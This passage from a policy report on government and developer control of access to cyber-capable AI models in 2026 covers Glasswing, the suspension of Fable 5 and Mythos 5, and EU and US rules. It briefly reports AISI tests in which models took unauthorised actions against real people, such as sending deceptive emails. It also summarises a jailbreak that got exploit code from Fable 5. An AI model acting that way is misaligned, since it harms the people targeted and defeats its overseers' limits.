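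Progress was slower when Anthropic searched other people's open-source software and reported the flaws it found. Its public ledger of these flaws hides the details of each until the maintainer has had time to fix it. On 9 November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published a critical analysis of the ledger. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic had yet to report another 193 and had withdrawn 419, and 1,654 were duplicates.

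About 4 percent of the reported flaws have been fixed. Garrity also gives a rate of about 0.6 percent, based on all 37,966 of the program's findings, but that is unfairly low. Most of those findings are candidates that nobody has checked or reported, so no maintainer could have fixed them.

Anthropic's own count of fixes is higher. As of 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two figures differ because the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic, and only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that the ledger omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Neither figure therefore measures the whole project. Mozilla's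 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed Garrity's total.

Timing also explains part of the gap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. Maintainers had at most a few weeks to address many of the new reports. But timing isn't the only cause of the low number of fixes. Anthropic had already acknowledged in May that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

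The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says that outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and that 94.2 percent were real. That figure counts duplicates and flaws that a maintainer sees no need to fix as real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess nine. One project is not enough to estimate an error rate for all the findings, but many of Anthropic's recent reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

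Garrity also tracked 442 vulnerabilities whose entries in the standard public catalogue credit Anthropic or can be traced to it, and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of the project.

Restricted access clearly helped well-staffed organisations find flaws, but they may not have needed a restricted model to fix many of them. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

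### Who was left out

All eleven partners that Anthropic named in April are based in the United States. Anthropic presented the project partly in terms of national security for the US and its allies, and named no foreign government among the first members. In June it extended the project abroad and said it intended to expand it much further. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had gained access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Government teams can now apply for Red Team Access, and OpenAI has a separate application for governments. But an electricity company outside the US that wants Anthropic's top tier must accept a review in which the US government takes part.

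A new security firm with one excellent tester may not qualify for Red Team Access, and independent testers cannot apply for either Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Firms that want to use these models for customers need further permission. Anthropic approves each service or product separately and does not yet accept products in which customers can write their own prompts to the model. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from serving customers and directs security companies to a partner programme, where it contacts applicants whose work it considers a good fit.

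Anthropic has responded by distributing the model's output more widely than the model itself. In August it began letting Claude Security use Mythos 5 for enterprise customers' scans, and started working with security companies to build the model into their products. A hospital could then receive a list of suggested patches without being able to ask Mythos for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious user has fewer ways to steer the model. That is probably right, and the approach also reaches defenders who would never pass a review. But they get only the functions that a vendor chooses to build, and the vendor needs Anthropic's approval.

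The two-day target for Defense Access is fast for a review, but it is a long wait for an organisation already dealing with a break-in, as Hugging Face was in July. Organisations would do well to apply before they need access.

Volunteer maintainers could apply from the start, and can now seek Defense Access or ask Anthropic to scan their projects. OpenAI runs a similar program, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part when ITPro reported on it. Maintainers mainly complain about workload. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports only in public because of what it calls an "avalanche" of them.

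Anthropic has responded with a $35 million fund for organisations that help secure open-source software. The fund provides Claude credits, which organisations can use to draft patches and sort reports, but not to pay maintainers directly for checking whether a patch breaks something else.

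## How the US government came to influence access lists in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. That summer the US government set up a voluntary process in which it and developers choose early users together. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days, and asked OpenAI to offer a new model only to customers that officials had approved.

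### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), President Trump first held the order back because he feared it would endanger the American lead over China, then issued a pared-down version within weeks. He signed it on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers access to models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to set up the process in consultation with several other offices.

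Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the public cannot tell how close a model is to the threshold. The definition considers only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

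Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before selected partners get early access, although some news reports describe them as a period before public release. A developer that planned to give banks early access on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order does not limit how long the banks could then use the model before its public release. It also gives no criteria for choosing partners, beyond the aims of secure innovation and better security for critical infrastructure, and does not explain what happens if the developer and the government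 disagree.

Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic's early lists favoured large organisations, but a list drawn up with the government could in principle include smaller ones.

Clause (c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department did not breach the clause when it used its export powers against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company left off a list could not sue under the order.

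The argument for this arrangement is that agencies need time to find out what a model can do before attackers get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares it to early government oversight of sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. It also says the scheme could fall short if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would also attract attackers.

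The Brennan Center asked who would do the testing, since the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, but that giving so much discretion to the NSA's director set a "dangerous precedent". The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

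### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, it received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive required it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the directive threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

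Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and large investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos had panicked the administration.

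The government had a serious case for acting, although Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release in April. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The letter cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services, and the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave this worry a factual basis. An attacker who bypasses the safeguards for a single day can keep any vulnerabilities found that day, so officials who suspect a breach have some reason to act before they know how bad it is.

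Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic replied that the marginal risk was small. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. These results make Amazon's discovery look minor, but officials may have been thinking about the next jailbreak, which might be more serious.

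The episode also shows a limit of early government access. Anthropic said it had tested the safeguards with the US government and Britain's AISI in the weeks before launch, but the US government still changed its mind three days after launch.

### The security experts' protest

Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. More than 80 security experts had signed it by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom. According to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026), the signatories argued that defenders needed the best models to fix flaws in old and new code before adversaries found them, and that no real risk justified taking those models away.

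Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings. She said they involved prompts for defensive work, and that no fix could block such prompts without making the model less useful to defenders. A demonstration of an exploit helps a security team confirm that a flaw is real, but it also gives an attacker a starting point. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research. Other experts warned that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders already relied on.

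The protest was strongest on Mythos 5, because Glasswing partners had no equal substitute for it. On Fable 5, the protest conflicted somewhat with Anthropic's own defence, because if older models could do the same routine security work, defenders who switched to them for a few weeks would not have lost much.

Some people suspected a political motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that it wasn't only about Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than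 an order like Anthropic's.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence to export chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. It had not previously sent a letter that covered every foreigner in the world.

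The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

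When someone in Canada types a question into Fable 5, the model stays where it is, and the user sees an answer but not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and Mayer Brown points to three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has relied on since. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors think Commerce doesn't already have it.

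Commerce could answer that access does give away some of the technology because it makes distillation possible, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exempt that version. A Lawfare analysis written before the letter became public was more favorable to the government and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

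Even if the letter was lawful, nationality was a poor way to judge who was dangerous. The directive would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while shutting out a security engineer in London. Commerce used export law because it had no comparable power to decide whether a model was safe to sell at home. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce might be able to act only through one-off private directives.

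On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. This restored Legion's access but did not settle whether the government could impose such controls again.

### How the government let the models return

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter exempted these partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Quartz put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

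On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying the decision followed a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

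Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced legitimate users. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for joint research.

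The government thus traded a legal requirement for promises that covered models Anthropic had not yet built. It also kept its influence over the access list after the controls ended. On the day Commerce lifted them, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its remaining American and foreign Glasswing partners.

Foreign customers had learned that the US government could cut off their access without notice. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI.

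### The gated release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the aim was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

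OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies had access and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a smaller government role, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios also reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve individual customers.

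OpenAI's tests gave some support to both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. The company also conceded that such thresholds cannot account for every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for its phased release.

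OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. It hoped that cooperating would lead to a wider release within weeks. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

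| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Some Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic | Unreleased |
| 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Roughly 100 approved organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow | Approved companies |
| 9 July | Public | Approved organisations | Public |

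The thirteen-day delay was short for the public, but it gave about 20 companies a head start on their competitors, and it was unclear what criteria those companies had met. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that the episode had formalised a practice of government approval before public release. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but it received the request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, and it could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused.

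### Gold Eagle and the dispute over partner lists

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that section 2(d) of the order called for (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that join voluntarily. Its stated job is to collect reports of software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and decide which need fixing first.

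If a bank, a software company and a federal agency all scan the same open-source program, its maintainer may receive three reports of one flaw. A clearinghouse can merge these into one confirmed report and tell the maintainer how urgent the flaw is. This would ease the overload that volunteers complained about under Glasswing. In its announcement, the White House (2026) also promised to reduce duplicate scanning and to send defenders prioritised advice on repairs. The announcement did not mention deciding who may use a model.

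Three days later, CNBC reported a much larger role for the government in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was taking over decisions about which companies could use the latest models. One person said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access. According to one source, the government would have to explicitly approve the partners involved in future releases, which left Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

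A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that taking part in its tests is voluntary. The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

That statement fits the text of the order but not the events of June, when Commerce did not leave the timing of Fable 5's return to Anthropic. CNBC's predictions relied on anonymous sources, and later events only partly confirmed them. When Anthropic reorganised its access programme in October, it reviewed applications for the top tier together with the government, but it did not mention government approval for the lower tiers in its published rules. In its rules for Daybreak, OpenAI describes itself as the decision-maker. The government seems to have gained a say over the most sensitive users, but not control of the whole list.

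### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it briefed the industry on the details. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, adds Google. The administration decided not to publish the document, so what outsiders know of it comes from people who were briefed.

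Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither the capabilities nor the risk was clearly defined. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days and should wait until it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies will review the model, keeping it in a high-security environment and logging access in detail.

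The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the limit would address a risk that release rules usually don't cover, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, which involved an unreleased model, had just demonstrated this risk.

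That attack and AISI's tests in July both strengthened the government's general case for seeing models early. In the tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The results show that a developer can't always predict what its model will do. They aren't evidence of what ordinary users could do, because AISI had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards.

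The White House declined to tell Axios why it was withholding the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Mitchell reports two defences of the decision: that it protects national security and that the document is still changing. The security argument is convincing for the benchmark. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn what American agencies consider dangerous.

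The case for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure than for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The government could publish how to apply to be a trusted partner, who decides, and how long decisions take, without revealing any test questions. The argument for withholding the document because it is still changing is also weak, since agencies regularly publish drafts.

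Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the arrangement as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request, arguing that the agencies responsible could not claim executive privilege. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency to do the job in public.

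Axios could not establish whether foreign governments, including allies, could be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and the British government did not respond. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted on 12 August that the administration had not said which models were likely to be covered or when testing would begin.

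### Open-weight developers and smaller laboratories

Officials said at the August meeting that the framework did not cover open-weight models for now, but that they were considering adding them. The exemption helps open-weight developers in one way, by letting them publish a model without waiting for officials or sharing secrets with them. This matters most to a small company trying to catch up with the leaders.

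But it could also cost them customers. Some people in the industry told Nolan they feared that customers would move to "government-approved" closed models. A hospital's lawyers, for example, might prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed to an open one that the framework does not cover, even though the review concerned hacking, not medicine. This shift is still a prediction, and a voluntary review that outsiders cannot read may not persuade many lawyers.

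The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall an open model if a problem turns up after release. It also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Including open models might not bring these in, however, because the American scheme is voluntary and Chinese companies would have little reason to give the NSA early access.

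Smaller laboratories complained that they did not know the rules. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, and smaller developers worried that the largest ones were shaping rules for everyone. Forlini's sources described the guest list somewhat differently, mentioning a variety of smaller companies.

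On 8 September Semafor reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while leaving everyone else uninformed. Companies that haven't read the framework can only learn what it says by asking, while those that have can plan a launch around a 30-day review, line up partners that officials are likely to accept, and train staff to answer officials' questions.

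Potential partners were confused too. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies wanted access to advanced models before their public release, but lacked clear information about the programme. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

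Applicants for Anthropic's top tier now know from its October rules that the government takes part in the review, but they still don't know how officials judge them or whether approval counts with any other developer.

### Withholding findings instead of a model

In December 2026 the restrictions extended from models to research findings. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret.

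The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

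Shevlane's distinction between a tool and information explains why this case is harder than that of Mythos. Anthropic can let a bank use Mythos, watch what it does and cut it off. But anyone who learns a mathematical method can use it on their own computers and explain it to others. The companies therefore can't offer many tiers of access. They can only choose whether to tell someone, and they can't withdraw the method afterwards.

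There are strong reasons to keep the weaknesses secret while vulnerable systems remain in use, since replacing cryptography across banks, phones and government networks takes years. But secrecy prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and because of it most organisations cannot tell which systems to fix first. The governments and companies that know the details can plan better than everyone else.

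Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

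The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports this, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third could do the same without telling anyone. Organisations that don't know which algorithms are weak can still protect themselves by moving to the post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected.

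## Laws that decide which models may be released openly

The Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, because no federal law covered which AI models a company may release. The European Union has had such a law, the AI Act, since 2024. It gives developers of open-source models fewer duties than developers of closed ones, unless the model is powerful enough to concern regulators.

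### The European exemption and where it ends

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires developers of these models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

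To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this strictly, ruling out licences that forbid commercial use or require users above a certain size to get separate permission. Kimi K3 would probably fail on this point alone, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from larger hosts. The Act would then treat K3 like a closed model for this purpose, even though anyone can download it.

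A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users.

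A common estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

A model trained on 30 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 56 billion parameters. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but a model of Kimi K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, would have to use no more than 2 percent of them to stay below the threshold. The exemption therefore mostly helps developers of smaller models.

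Above the threshold, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. A developer that meets these duties can publish the weights without seeking approval. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but this wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

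### How well training compute measures danger

Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. It is also a single number that doesn't depend on who chooses the test questions. For years it was a fairly good guide to what a model could do.

Training compute has become a worse measure of a model's capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

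This matters most in California, whose law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside that definition. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, but duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report, would not cover its models below it. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover any Claude models between the two, though Kaplan did not say how many there are.

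Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, the latter well below the European threshold. The Commission can change its threshold, but a much lower one would also cover many harmless models.

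Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates could put a model in the wrong category, so it needs the developer's own records.

Regulators can still use compute to choose which models to examine, then use tests to find out which of those are dangerous. The AI Act partly works this way, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. A law that used 10²⁶ operations as its only criterion would have missed much of the frontier in 2026. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by relying on direct measurements of hacking ability, but these are made in secret and cover no other ability.

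### What Europe asks of a developer that cannot watch its users

The Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and asks developers to keep looking for signs of danger after release.

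A company that hosts its model can search its logs for misuse. For developers that can't, the Code suggests other sources, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, evaluations by outside users, and searches of code repositories, forums and social media. These methods work best for misuse that people talk about. OpenAI had the same difficulty detecting misuse of GPT-2 in 2019.

The Code therefore puts more weight on what a developer does before release. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning or bypass them by jailbreaking, given how the developer distributes the model. A filter on a chat page would do little to meet this requirement if the weights were public. The Code also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, including keeping the weights private at first. Staged release, which OpenAI experimented with for GPT-2, is now a recognised way to reduce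 risk under European law.

Developers must also protect their weights from theft until they publish them. The Code drops this requirement for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, but it means that one careless publication relaxes the security rules for every weaker model. The same weakness troubled the institute in the Wren example.

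Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" promote open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. This is too harsh on the EU, which has at least written down what developers should do, but the criticism is partly fair about misuse after release.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers a year later, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are still in their grace period in December 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has to comply now. The Act covers foreign developers that put models on the European market, but a fine is a weaker threat to a company with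 no office and few paying customers in Europe.

### Three bills in Congress and one from Anthropic

American lawmakers began later but have gone further in some respects. On 23 July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The original bill would have scaled its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and the bill's national standards were meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

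Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

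In October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The Next Web described its main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

| Proposal | Who evaluates | How a release can be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
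| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The government must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

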